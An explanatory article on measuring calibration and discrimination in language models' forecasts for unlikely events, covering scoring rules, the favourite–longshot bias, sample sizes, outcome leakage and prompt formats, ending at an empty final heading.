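# Separating calibration from discrimination in language models' probabilities for long-shot events

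## What can be wrong with a small probability

People ask language models how likely events such as coups and bond defaults are. Many of the events people most want forecasts for are long shots, meaning they have a chance of roughly 10% or less. A single outcome reveals almost nothing about a long-shot forecast, because a forecaster who says 3% will look right nearly every time, even if the true chance is 1% or 8%. Exposing an error requires comparing a large batch of forecasts with what happened, and there are two separate kinds of error to look for.

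Suppose two models answer the same 1,200 questions about unlikely events, and 60 of the events happen. Model A gives every event a probability of 5%. Model B gives 5% to 1,000 of the events and 20% to the other 200. Of the 1,000 events that Model B put at 5%, 20 happen (2%). Of the 200 that it put at 20%, 40 happen (20%).

Model A's 5% matches how often the events happen, but it doesn't help readers tell which events to worry about. Model B's 5% is two and a half times too high, but Model B identifies a group of questions that contains two thirds of the events and only a sixth of the questions.

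### Calibration, discrimination and scores

A language model's stated probability is the number it writes when asked how likely an event is, such as Model B's 20%. The base rate is the share of questions in the sample on which the event happened, here 60 out of 1,200, or 5%. Calibration is agreement between each stated probability and how often the events given that probability happen. Model A is calibrated, while Model B is calibrated at 20% but not at 5%. Discrimination is giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Model B has a good deal of it, but Model A has none because it gives every event the same probability.

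Anyone who knows the base rate can be perfectly calibrated by giving it as the probability for every question. Meteorologists' standard version of this is the climatological forecast, which gives the historical frequency for the place and date. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, observe that such forecasts are calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness, which is how concentrated a forecast is. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, had already warned that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies does not show how useful the forecasts are. One also has to know how often the forecaster gives a high or low probability.

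Brier's paper also supplied the most common way of grading such forecasts. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between stated probability and outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A stated 5% costs 0.0025 when the event fails to happen and 0.9025 when it does. Over the 1,200 questions Model A averages 0.0475 and Model B 0.0438, so Model B wins in spite of its miscalibration. (Brier's original version adds up the errors on "rain" and on "no rain", which makes it run from 0 to 2 and come out at twice the modern figure. His own example has ten rain forecasts scoring 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a flat 30% every time would have scored 0.42.)

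The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It penalizes near-certain errors far more heavily than the Brier score does. With natural logarithms, a forecaster who gave 5% to an event that happened gets −3.0, one who gave it 0.1% gets −6.9, and one who gave it zero gets minus infinity. The first two forecasters' Brier scores are much closer, at 0.90 and 0.998. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), the forecasting platform Metaculus uses the log score and Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score. The same paper notes that the literature is split on whether a high score should be good or bad, so comparing published figures requires checking the sign first. In the form used here, a log score closer to zero is better.

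Each of these is a proper scoring rule, which means that its expected value is best when the forecaster states the true belief. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If a forecaster believes the chance is *p* and states *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

and the last term vanishes only when *q* equals *p*. Someone who believes 5% expects a score of 0.0475 from saying so, and 0.05 from saying either 0% or 10%.

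Even a simple score can lack this property. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, lists absolute loss, the distance between forecast and outcome, alongside the other two. Its expected value is *p* + *q*(1 − 2*p*), which is smallest at *q* = 0 for any *p* below one half. A forecaster graded on absolute loss should therefore answer "0%" to every long shot, whatever its exact probability. This rules out absolute loss for work on small probabilities.

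### The bias at the racetrack

Horse race betting revealed a fault in small probabilities long before people used computers to estimate them. In pari-mutuel betting, the usual system at American tracks, all the money bet on a race goes into one pool. The track takes a cut, and the holders of winning tickets share the rest. The bets therefore set the odds, and if a horse attracts a tenth of the pool, the crowd has in effect given it a 10% chance of winning.

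Griffith (1949), in *Odds Adjustments by American Horse-Race Bettors*, grouped horses by their odds, using data weighted to represent 1,386 races from 1947, and counted how many in each group won. On the whole, the odds were close to the actual frequencies of winning, but horses at long odds won less often than the betting implied, and horses at short odds won more often. After correction for the track's cut, the error changed direction at a winning chance of about 16%. Griffith repeated the count on races from August 1934, when bettors had far less money, and found that the error changed direction at 18%.

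Later writers usually cite a larger study, Ali's *Probability and Utility Estimates for Racetrack Bettors* (1977, reprinted 2008), which covers 20,247 harness races. According to Jullien and Salanié's *Empirical Evidence on the Preferences of Racetrack Bettors* (2005), Ali sorted horses by their rank in the betting, from favourite downwards, and compared the average odds at each rank with the share of horses at that rank that won. Like Griffith, Ali found that bettors overestimated low chances and underestimated high ones. This pattern is called the favourite–longshot bias, and it means that events priced at 5% happen less than 5% of the time.

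In *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, Snowberg and Wolfers (2010) measured the bias using 6.4 million horse starts in the United States from 1992 to 2001. Backing the favourite in every race lost 5.5% of the money staked. Backing horses at random lost 23%, and backing horses at 100/1 or longer lost about 61%. If bets at exactly 100/1 lose 61%, those horses win about one race in 260, while the odds taken at face value imply one in 101. The track's cut explains some of that gap but not all of it, because the cut also applies to bets on favourites, which lost far less.

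Economists have two standard explanations. One is that some bettors have a taste for risk. They accept a worse average return for the chance of a huge payout, and their money pushes down the odds on outsiders. Ali favoured a version of this explanation, and estimated that the representative bettor loves risk and takes more risk as his money runs out. Whelan (2026), in *Pari-Mutuel Betting Markets and the Favourite-Longshot Bias*, notes that the theory does not easily explain why people who gamble also buy insurance, and that it is hard to believe anyone knowingly gives up more than half of a stake for the thrill.

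The other explanation is that bettors misperceive probabilities. Psychologists have found in the laboratory that people are poor at telling small probabilities from tiny ones and so price them alike. Snowberg and Wolfers fitted their data with a standard curve for this distortion, which treats a true chance *p* as exp(−(−ln *p*)^0.928). Under that curve, the relative distortion grows as the chance shrinks. Bettors treat a 5% chance as 6.3%, a 1% chance as 1.6%, and a 0.1% chance as about 0.25%, or two and a half times its true value.

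Odds on a single winner can't distinguish the theories, because each can be fitted to those odds exactly. Snowberg and Wolfers therefore tested them on compound bets such as the exacta, which pays if the bettor names the first two horses in the right order. If bettors love risk, they should accept poor returns on an exacta simply because it is usually a very long shot. If they misjudge probabilities one horse at a time, the price of an exacta on two middling horses should reflect only their small errors about each horse. The misperception model came closer to the actual price than the risk-love model for 57.9% of 197,551 exactas and 71.1% of 137,756 trifectas (bets on the first three in order).

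That is good evidence for misperception, but only for the kind in which bettors misjudge each horse's chance in turn. As Snowberg and Wolfers note, bettors who misjudge the combined chance of the whole exacta would produce the same prices as risk-lovers. Neither model fits well at very long odds.

*The Favorite Longshot Midas* (2018) argues that tracks mislead uninformed bettors by publishing predictions that inflate the chances of outsiders. Whelan prefers a rival explanation, also going back to Ali, in which nobody needs to misjudge small probabilities or love risk. If bettors disagree about a two-horse race and their opinions are spread evenly around the truth, half of them would back each horse at fair odds. But equal money on both horses produces equal odds, so fair odds cannot last, and the odds settle somewhere between fair and even. In Whelan's version, the average payout on a bet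 with true chance *p* is proportional to *p*/(*p* + σ), where σ measures the disagreement. When σ is 0.1, that factor is 0.9 for a 90% favourite and 0.5 for a 10% outsider.

Only some of the explanations could apply to language models. A model that answers "5%" isn't placing a bet, so a taste for long odds can't be what raises the number, and no betting pool comes between its estimate and the number it states. Something like misperception could still affect a model, but this has to be tested rather than assumed from racetrack evidence, because the bias doesn't appear in every betting market. Snowberg and Wolfers cite studies of Hong Kong and Japanese races that found no bias, and *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026), a paper on present-day prediction markets, cites earlier work on baseball and ice hockey betting that found the opposite bias.

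### Two directions of error

A small probability can be too high or too low. Suppose a model assigns a 5% probability to each event in a batch. If 2% of them happen, the stated probability was too high, as the crowd's is for outsiders. This error is in the longshot direction and is more generally called hedging, which means stating probabilities that are not extreme enough. If 15% of them happen, the stated probability was too low, and the model was overconfident.

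The second label confuses people because a probability that is too low doesn't sound overconfident. But the forecaster is too confident that the event will not happen. Giving an event a 5% chance means giving a 95% chance that it won't happen, and a forecaster whose 95% predictions are wrong 15% of the time is overconfident in the everyday sense. By the same reasoning, a hedging forecaster's 95% predictions come true more than 95% of the time.

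Older papers can add to the confusion because Brier used "hedging" for a different fault, stating something other than one's belief to get a better score. Proper scoring rules are designed to remove the incentive to do this.

A sample made up entirely of long shots is not enough to determine why a model overestimates them. If events the model puts at 5% happen 2% of the time, it may be pulling all its probabilities towards the middle, or it may be overestimating the chance of everything, including likely events. Telling these apart requires forecasts at the high end, where the first error makes the stated probabilities too low and the second makes them too high.

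### What a formula can repair

Once we know that events Model B puts at 5% happen 2% of the time, we can correct its forecasts by replacing every 5% with 2% and leaving every 20% unchanged. Recalibration does this with a function fitted to resolved questions. It can't improve Model A, which gives the same 5% forecast 1,200 times, because the function must replace identical forecasts with a single number, and the best single number is already 5%.

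| | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (closer to zero is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.0475 | −0.199 |
| Model B as stated | 0.0438 | −0.175 |
| Model B after recalibration | 0.0430 | −0.165 |

Recalibration can matter in practice even when the gain looks small in the table and smaller still on the Brier score. Suppose each event would cost its victim $100,000 and a $3,000 precaution prevents the loss entirely. The precaution is worth buying whenever the chance of the event is above 3%. Model A gives every case 5%, so someone relying on it would buy the precaution in all 1,200 cases, at a cost of $3.6 million. Model B's raw probabilities, 5% and 20%, are also above the threshold, so they lead to the same purchases despite the model's better discrimination. Recalibration lowers the probability for the 1,000 safer cases to 2%, below the threshold. Buying the precaution for only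 the other 200 costs $600,000, and the 20 unprotected losses cost $2 million, so the total falls by $1 million.

Model A needs better information or better reasoning, and both are harder to get than a formula, so it helps to know which fault a model has before trying to fix it. Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, describes calibration as freedom from systematic mistakes and discrimination as information content, and separates them with a method that meteorologists have used since the 1970s to divide a score into parts. Pohle applied it to the inflation and growth forecasts of the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which are much worse for the next quarter than for the current one. The forecasts showed no sign of miscalibration, but those for the next quarter contained less information. They still clearly beat the standard statistical benchmark,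 which suggests that much of the difficulty lay in the economy and that other forecasters would have faced it too.

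## Choosing questions and counting how many are needed

Model B gave a 5% chance to each of 1,000 events, and 20 of them happened. With that many forecasts, there is little doubt that 5% was too high. If two out of only 100 such events had happened, the rate would still have been 2%, but the evidence would have been weak, because when 100 independent events each have a true chance of 5%, two or fewer happen about 12% of the time.

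### What a claim about the tail costs

To plan a test, choose the stated probability *p*₀ and a true rate *p*₁ that the test should be able to tell from it. Then choose two error rates. The usual choices are a two-sided 5% test, which wrongly flags a calibrated model one time in twenty, and 80% power, which means catching an error of the chosen size four times in five. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, treats the same problem for defective parts, using a normal approximation to the binomial distribution. With that approximation, the number of forecasts needed is

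*n* = [ (1.96 √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₀ − *p*₁) ]²

For a stated 5% and a true 3%, the top of the fraction is 0.427 + 0.143 = 0.570. Dividing by the difference of 0.02 and squaring gives about 800 questions.

| Stated | True | Forecasts needed | Events if the stated figure is right | Events if the true figure is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 47 | 23 | 14 |
| 5% | 3% | 800 | 40 | 24 |
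| 1% | 0.5% | 2,600 | 26 | 13 |
| 0.5% | 0.3% | 8,500 | 42 | 25 |

The number of forecasts needed rises steeply down the table, but the number of events stays in the low dozens. Testing long shots takes many forecasts because the events rarely happen. Only forecasts near the stated probability count, so if a model gives about 5% to one question in ten, collecting 800 such forecasts takes 8,000 questions.

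Most bins will hold only a handful of events, so the choice of confidence interval matters. The textbook interval for an observed rate *r* among *N* forecasts is *r* ± 1.96 √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*N*). For two events in 100 it runs from −0.7% to 4.7%, which includes impossible values and wrongly suggests that 5% is ruled out. With no events at all it shrinks to a single point at zero, and so does a bootstrap interval, which comes from resampling the data. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval instead (or a simple Bayesian one). With *z* = 1.96 it is

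[ *r* + *z*²/2*N* ± *z* √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*N* + *z*²/4*N*²) ] / (1 + *z*²/*N*)

For two events in 100, the 95% Wilson interval is 0.6% to 7.0%, so a true rate of 5% remains possible. For no events in 100, the interval is zero to 3.7%. In simulations with 100 questions and true rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, Bowyer and colleagues found that the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. Its coverage is lower for rare events, at about 80% when the true rate is 3%.

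Even a well-constructed confidence interval is misleading if its bin was chosen for having the largest deviation. Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, examined 178 resolved contracts from the prediction market Polymarket. The most extreme of their ten bins held 33 contracts priced between 20% and 30%, of which only 12% came true, a deviation of 1.7 standard errors. Taken alone, that bin looks like evidence of a strong longshot bias, but if all ten bins were calibrated, the chance of at least one deviation that large, in either direction, would be about 60%. The lower six bins together held 160 contracts and had 50 events where the prices implied 60. A calibrated market would produce a gap at least that large about 9% of the time. Zhang and Zhao concluded that their sample was too small to establish the bias.

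Many tests measure whether a model beats the market, and they need their own sample-size calculation. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026), a benchmark that compares AI agents with Polymarket prices, defines an agent's edge as the market's Brier score minus the agent's. It estimates that detecting an edge of 0.02 takes about 350 forecasts, and an edge of 0.01 about 1,400. Both figures assume a one-sided 5% test, 80% power, independent events that happen half the time, and an agent whose probabilities differ from the market's by 15 percentage points.

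For a long shot, if the market's probability is 5%, the agent's is 3% and the agent is exactly right, its expected edge in Brier score is only 0.0004. The paper's formula then gives about 1,800 forecasts. The agent gets the better Brier score whenever fewer than 4% of the events happen, so the test has to distinguish 3% from 4%, which is harder than distinguishing 3% from 5%. The paper also prints a leaderboard with entries such as "claude-opus-4-5" and "gpt-5-2", but the names are placeholders and the scores are simulated, so they are not evidence about any model.

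### Questions that share an event or a cause

All these numbers assume that the outcomes are independent. Prediction markets often break this assumption by listing a separate question for every candidate in one election or every possible deadline for one ceasefire.

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe a conclave of 100 cardinals, with one question about each cardinal's chance of becoming pope. A forecaster who gives everyone 1% is certain to look perfectly calibrated, because exactly one cardinal becomes pope. Another forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners and about 0.5% to each of the rest. If a front-runner wins, one in five of the 10% forecasts comes true and none of the 0.5% forecasts do. Paleka and colleagues say the second forecaster is much worse calibrated but clearly more useful. But a single conclave can't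 show that the second forecaster is miscalibrated, because the same event settles all 100 questions. Over many conclaves, a tenth of such front-runners might win, as forecast.

A hidden common cause is harder to spot. In another of their examples, someone secretly flips a fair coin to decide whether every coin in a long series has a two-thirds or a one-third chance of heads. One forecaster always says 2/3 and another always says 1/3. A third, who is calibrated, says 1/2, the right probability for anyone who hasn't seen the secret flip. Whichever way that flip lands, the forecaster whose probability matches the series has an expected log score of −0.64 per coin, the calibrated one −0.69 and the remaining one −0.87. With 100 coins, the calibrated forecaster comes first only about 4% of the time, and each of the others wins about 48% of the time. Averaged over many secret flips, the calibrated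 forecaster does best, at −0.69 against −0.75 for the others. But a leaderboard built on one period is like a single secret flip, so its winner may just have guessed right about an election or war that drove the other outcomes.

When long-shot questions share a hidden cause, correct forecasts can appear to show the favourite–longshot bias. Suppose 800 questions all depend on whether a war breaks out, which has a 10% chance. Each event has a 32% chance if there is a war and a 2% chance if there isn't, so 5% is the correct forecast for every question. Nine times in ten, there is no war and about 16 events happen instead of the expected 40. A test that treats the questions as independent will then show that 5% was far too high, and a forecaster who always said 2% will get a better score. One time in ten, war breaks out, about 256 events happen, and the same correct forecasts look far too low.

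When questions come in groups, survey statisticians multiply the number needed by roughly 1 + ρ(*n* − 1), where *n* is the average group size and ρ is the correlation within groups. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, quotes this correction. With five questions per event and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.2, so the required number of forecasts rises from 800 to about 1,800. The effect can be larger in practice. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors for a reading test with several questions about each passage. Allowing for the grouping tripled them, which is equivalent to having a ninth as many questions. Asking a model the same question ten times doesn't produce ten independent forecasts either, and Miller advises averaging the repeats first.

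A more flexible remedy is to resample by event:

1. Put every question that hangs on the same event into one group, along with any repeated forecasts.
2. Draw groups at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original sample. A group drawn twice counts twice.
3. Recalculate the statistic of interest, such as the share of 5% forecasts that came true.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

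A comparison of two models should keep their forecasts for each question together and resample the difference in their scores. The method needs enough groups (*GYROval* cites a conventional minimum of about 50) and at least a few events. It can't reveal a cause that affected every group in the sample. To address this, Paleka and colleagues recommend testing on several separate periods, each with its own forecast date and outcome dates, so that any one election is still unknown in only one period.

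### Which questions to include

A sample also needs questions where "yes" is very likely, because long shots alone can't separate a bias towards one answer from hedging or overconfidence. A model biased towards "no" might give 3% instead of 5% for an unlikely resignation, and 93% instead of 95% for a report appearing on time. An overconfident model might also give 3% for the resignation, but it would go above 95% for the report. Asking both whether an event will happen and whether it won't is an easy way to check for this bias, but the two questions still count as one event.

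The choice of questions should not depend on their outcomes. Keeping only the long shots that happened would make the forecaster who gave the highest probabilities look best, and less obvious versions of this mistake are common. Paleka and colleagues found "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" in a set of questions that had resolved by January 2024. Only a "yes" could have resolved it so early. At least 3.8% of that set had this flaw, which distorts results most for long shots, because unlikely events with distant deadlines enter the sample only if they happen. Evaluators can avoid this by including only questions for which either answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

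Questions written from news reports have a similar problem. One real question asks whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. A sensible forecaster would have given this a probability near zero, but someone wrote the question because a body was found there. Enough questions like this will make any such forecaster look overconfident.

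Errors in recording outcomes also matter more for long shots. If 1% of outcomes are recorded wrongly, events with a true chance of 0.5% will appear to happen about 1.5% of the time. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1–5% when an AI search tool decides the outcomes. They also show that such errors undermine the log score's incentive for honesty. If 1% of outcomes are recorded wrongly and true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a forecaster scores better by never giving a probability below about 2%.

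Some benchmarks exclude long shots on purpose. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) dropped markets priced below 10% or above 90% to keep the questions uncertain. In the remaining markets, events that Claude Sonnet 5 put near 5% happened 38% of the time. The model was severely overconfident on those questions, but the market had priced every one of them at 10% or more when they were selected. The result doesn't show how accurate the model's 5% forecasts are on ordinary long shots, where the market might agree with it.

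Long shots need their own sample and their own score, because averaging them with even contests can hide skill at predicting them. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with a 50% base rate and 50 with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows only the base rate for the even contests would average 0.125 on the Brier score, where lower is better. One who knows only the base rate for the rare events but cuts the error on the even contests from 0.25 to 0.15 would do better, averaging about 0.10.

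### Leaked outcomes

Testing a model on events that have already resolved saves months of waiting, but the model may have learned the outcomes in training or may find them through search.

Stated training cutoffs do not reliably prevent this. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) found that the documents from the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee in one model's training data ended a year before the stated cutoff. A model can also know about events after its stated cutoff. Paleka and colleagues got a version of GPT-4o to describe a meeting held after its official cutoff, though they note that it could have guessed the date from earlier reports. A model's release date is a safer limit, provided that nobody later adds news to its standing instructions.

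Comparing scores before and after the cutoff isn't enough to establish leakage. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, scored five models only on questions that resolved after their cutoffs. Four still did significantly better on the older questions, the pattern auditors usually read as leakage. Models legitimately know more about the period just after their training ends than about later periods.

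Search is a bigger source of leakage. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, searched for pages on 393 resolved questions, using Google's filter to exclude pages from after a given date. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after that date, and for 41% at least one page gave the answer outright. On 93 questions for which such pages existed, a model's Brier score was 0.24 with clean pages and 0.11 with strongly leaking ones. Tao and colleagues repeated their searches after the outcomes were known, and one search provider's date-filtered results all but stated the outcome for 92% of the questions. Stricter filtering helps. *OracleProto* (2026) found later facts in only 1.37% of the search results that passed its filter, but a model may read dozens of results for each question, so later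 facts can still reach it.

Zhang and Stadie describe leakage as a pull towards the outcome that turns an honest forecast *p* into (1 − *w*)*p* + *wy*, where *y* is the outcome (1 or 0) and *w* is the strength of the leak. The Brier penalty falls by a share *w*(2 − *w*), so a leak of strength one half removes 75% of it. If the honest forecast was 5%, that leak raises it to 52.5% for events that happened and lowers it to 2.5% for events that didn't. The penalty falls from 0.90 to 0.23 for each event that happened, but by only 0.002 for each that didn't. Almost all the unearned gain comes from the long shots that happened. The leak also moves those events out of the low bin, so none of the events still forecast at 2.5% happen. A model whose honest forecasts were calibrated but uninformative then seems to discriminate very well and to have a longshot bias.

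Zhang and Stadie tested this by training two copies of a model on the same text, except that one copy's documents stated the outcomes of forecasting questions. At the highest dose, the inflation was 13 times as large on the hardest fifth of the questions as on the easiest. The model absorbed less of the most surprising outcomes than the formula predicts, so the formula is better treated as an upper limit for long shots that happened. The copy trained on outcomes also shifted towards "no" in general, because 83% of the outcomes in its documents were "no".

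Search results can reveal that the answer to a question is "no" without stating it. For a question asked in 2021 about a US–Iran war by 2024, El Lahib and colleagues' search returned a timeline of the conflict that ran to 2025 and listed no war. A model that reads this timeline can safely give a probability near zero. A filter that checks only for reports of the event will miss this kind of leak, which matters for long shots because most of them resolve "no". ForecastGym avoids the problem by saving search results every two days while questions are open and later showing models only those results.

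## Getting a model to state a small probability

A test of long shots needs the model to state the probability that an event happens. If the model writes a different quantity, even a clean set of questions tests the wrong thing. Researchers use the word "confidence" both for the probability of an event and for the chance that the model's own answer is right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) uses the second definition.

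On a yes/no question, the probability of the event and the model's confidence in its answer determine each other. A model that gives a coup a 3% chance should answer "no" with 97% confidence. Anyone who mistakes that 97% for the probability of the coup gets the forecast badly wrong. This mistake distorts long shots and favourites the most, since near 50% it might only change 48% to 52%.

### Confidence in an answer

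Most of the research measures a model's confidence in an answer. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) summarizes a 2024 study by Xiong and colleagues, who found that models mostly stated confidence between 80% and 100%, and mostly in multiples of five.

Newer models still favour a few round numbers. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 3,100 questions on general knowledge, arithmetic and common misconceptions, and had them state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. Each model's three most frequent numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its responses. No model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values, and about nine responses in ten were multiples of five. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68% of the questions and was right on only 79% of those. Small models can be worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*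 (2026) cites tests in which models with 3 to 9 billion parameters reported near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right.

Dai and Wang also varied the scale on which models stated their confidence. They measured how well a model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones, relative to how well it did the task, with 1 meaning that no information was lost. All the models scored higher on a scale of 0 to 20 than on 0 to 100. GPT-5.2 rose from 0.92 to 0.95, and LLaMA-4-Maverick from 0.82 to 0.89. The models kept rounding even on an unusual scale. When the prompt asked for a number between 3 and 38, at least 58% of each model's responses were multiples of five, and up to 21% fell well outside the range.

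The advice to use a 0–20 scale doesn't suit long shots, because the smallest whole-number answer above zero is 5%. Dai and Wang's measure also divides responses at 90% or 95% confidence, which tests whether a model separates near-certainty from everything else. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026), smaller scales increased the error on problems whose correct probability follows from the numbers given.

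Kumaran tested whether stated confidence measures correctness. Four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, answered multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence. Each model later saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". The confidence ratings were poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a right answer had received a higher rating than a wrong one was between 0.51 and 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing. The same ratings were better at predicting which answers the model would later choose to give, typically by about 0.20. Calibrated probabilities computed from the model's internal scores for the answer options separated right from wrong better than the ratings did, at 0.62 to 0.80. In four reasoning models, stated confidence also predicted the choice to give an answer better than it predicted correctness.

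The rounding probably carries over to long shots. If the confidence levels a model gives most often for the answer "no" are 90%, 95% and 100%, the matching probabilities for the event are 10%, 5% and 0%, which leaves three values for every long shot. Models' ratings also crowd at the extremes in tasks other than rating confidence in an answer. In another study that Jhang cites, Kamath and colleagues had people and eight reasoning models rate how likely one everyday event was to follow from another. The models' ratings clustered towards both ends of the scale, while people's ratings spread along it.

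Kumaran's result applies less directly to forecasts, because a model can give a probability without first committing to an answer. It becomes relevant when the prompt asks for a "yes" or "no" before the number.

### KalshiBench

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) uses a prompt of that kind. The paper introduces KalshiBench, a set of questions from the US prediction market Kalshi, and tests five models on 300 questions that resolved in October and November 2025. About 40% of the events happened.

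The model had to answer "yes" or "no" and then give a number from 0 to 100 for its confidence that the answer was "yes". The prompt ended with an instruction to be calibrated, so that the model would be correct about 70% of the time when it was 70% confident. The number was defined as the probability of the event, but this instruction describes confidence in an answer, so a model that had just answered "no" could easily write 90 to mean that "no" was 90% likely.

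GPT-5.2 seems to have done this almost every time. It answered "no" to 231 questions but wrote only one number below 50%. Its yes/no answers were right 65.3% of the time, but if every number of 50% or more were counted as a "yes", it would have been right on only 41% of the questions, roughly the share of events that happened.

Nel measures calibration by treating each stated confidence as the probability that the event will happen. GPT-5.2 stated a confidence of 90% or more 104 times, with an average of 95.9%, and 33.7% of those events happened. Nel calls this accuracy worse than chance. But the paper also reports that only 27.7% of GPT-5.2's answers were wrong when its confidence was above 90%. Both figures can be correct if most of those high confidences were in the answer "no".

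If all of GPT-5.2's numbers were confidence in its own answers, the published averages imply a Brier score of about 0.25, compared with the 0.433 Nel reports. That would be close to the 0.24 from always stating the base rate. GPT-5.2 would still have been overconfident, since its average confidence was 80% and only 65% of its answers were right. This is an inference from the paper's tables, and confirming it would require the individual responses.

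The other models' counts suggest that they made the same mistake to different degrees. A model that always stated the probability of the event should give a number below 50% about as often as it answers "no".

| Model | "No" answers | Numbers below 50% | Reported Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 0.227 |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 0.346 |
| Kimi-K2 (292 usable responses) | 211 | 70 | 0.347 |
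| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 0.339 |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 0.433 |

The models whose numbers match their answers best and worst also have the best and worst scores, respectively. Much of the reported miscalibration therefore seems to come from reading the numbers as the wrong quantity. That weakens Nel's conclusion, based mainly on GPT-5.2, that extended reasoning harms calibration.

Claude Opus 4.5's numbers are the safest to treat as event probabilities. It gave 36 forecasts below 10%, averaging 5.4%, and seven of those events happened (19.4%). The 95% Wilson interval for that rate, 10% to 35%, excludes 5.4%, so Claude appears to have been overconfident on these questions that unlikely events wouldn't happen. The evidence is thin because the interval assumes independent events and would include 5.4% without three of the seven that happened.

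Qwen3-235B looks much worse at the low end. Its 73 numbers below 10% averaged 3.9%, but 26 of the events (36%) happened. Such low numbers make little sense as confidence in an answer the model has just chosen, so this may be real overconfidence. But the model reported different quantities on different questions, so it may have misused the scale in other ways too.

### Percentages, odds or "1 in N"

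A safer prompt asks only for the probability that the event happens, without first asking for a yes/no answer. It should also define the ends of the scale. In early trials for *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) noticed that models sometimes reversed the scale, giving higher numbers to less likely events. In their final prompts, they defined 0, 50 and 100 and stated that a higher number always meant a more likely event.

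Evaluators can check for this mistake by including questions that state the correct probability. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) included 15 scenarios that stated a probability, such as an acceptance rate of 25%, and every model tested repeated the figure. A few items with stated chances of 2% and 98% would expose a model that reverses the scale or reports its confidence in an answer.

Words such as "unlikely" are a poor substitute for numerical probabilities. Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models what probability each of 11 expressions stood for, and compared the results with a summary of 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people, but most gave "unlikely" and "improbable" higher probabilities than people did. The models averaged about 51% for "possible", compared with about 37% for people. An evaluator who converts a model's "unlikely"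 into a percentage adds the difference between the model's usage and people's to any error already in the forecast.

The choice of numerical format matters more as the probability gets smaller. Here is how a chance of 0.4% looks in four formats:

| Format | A 0.4% chance | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Whole percentages | 0% or 1% | The answer is either zero or two and a half times too high |
| Percentages with decimals | 0.4% | The model may write 0.004, the same chance as a fraction, which looks like 0.004% |
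| Odds | 249 to 1 against | The model may put the two numbers in the wrong order |
| "1 in N" | 1 in 250 | Likely events are awkward to express (95% is 1 in 1.05) |

Dai and Wang and Jhang compared scales of different lengths, not odds with percentages, so the choice between odds and percentages rests mainly on arithmetic. Percentages with decimals are a good default because they work for both long shots and favourites. "1 in N" is worth trying when every event is very unlikely. A model that tends to give round numbers could still answer 1 in 100, 1 in 200, 1 in 500 or 1 in 1,000, whereas one that rounds percentages to multiples of five has no option between 0% and 5%.

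Requiring whole percentages can make a model appear to have a favourite–longshot bias. Suppose a model correctly estimated a 0.2% chance for each of 1,000 events, but had to answer in whole percentages and avoided zero. It would write 1% every time. Its forecasts would imply ten events, but only about two would happen, so it would seem to overestimate long shots fivefold. If it rounded down instead, it would give 0% to the events that happened, and its log score would be minus infinity.

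A model may not use decimals even when the prompt allows them. In one of Jhang's examples, the prompt described a keen birdwatcher and asked how likely he was to be a long-haul truck driver who belonged to a birdwatching club. The prompt allowed decimals, and GPT-6.1 Sol answered 2%. When a separate prompt asked for five estimates with weights, the model gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%. Running a small batch and counting the different values below 10% is worth doing before collecting thousands of forecasts.

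A prompt along these lines covers the points so far:

> Estimate the probability that the event below will happen by the stated date. 0% means it certainly will not happen and 100% means it certainly will, so a higher number always means the event is more likely. Use decimals if needed. After any reasoning, write only the probability on the last line, with a percent sign.

The prompt contains no sample probability, because a model might copy one. Jhang checked for similar copying by counting how often models' answers repeated a percentage from the problem.

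### Limits on extreme answers

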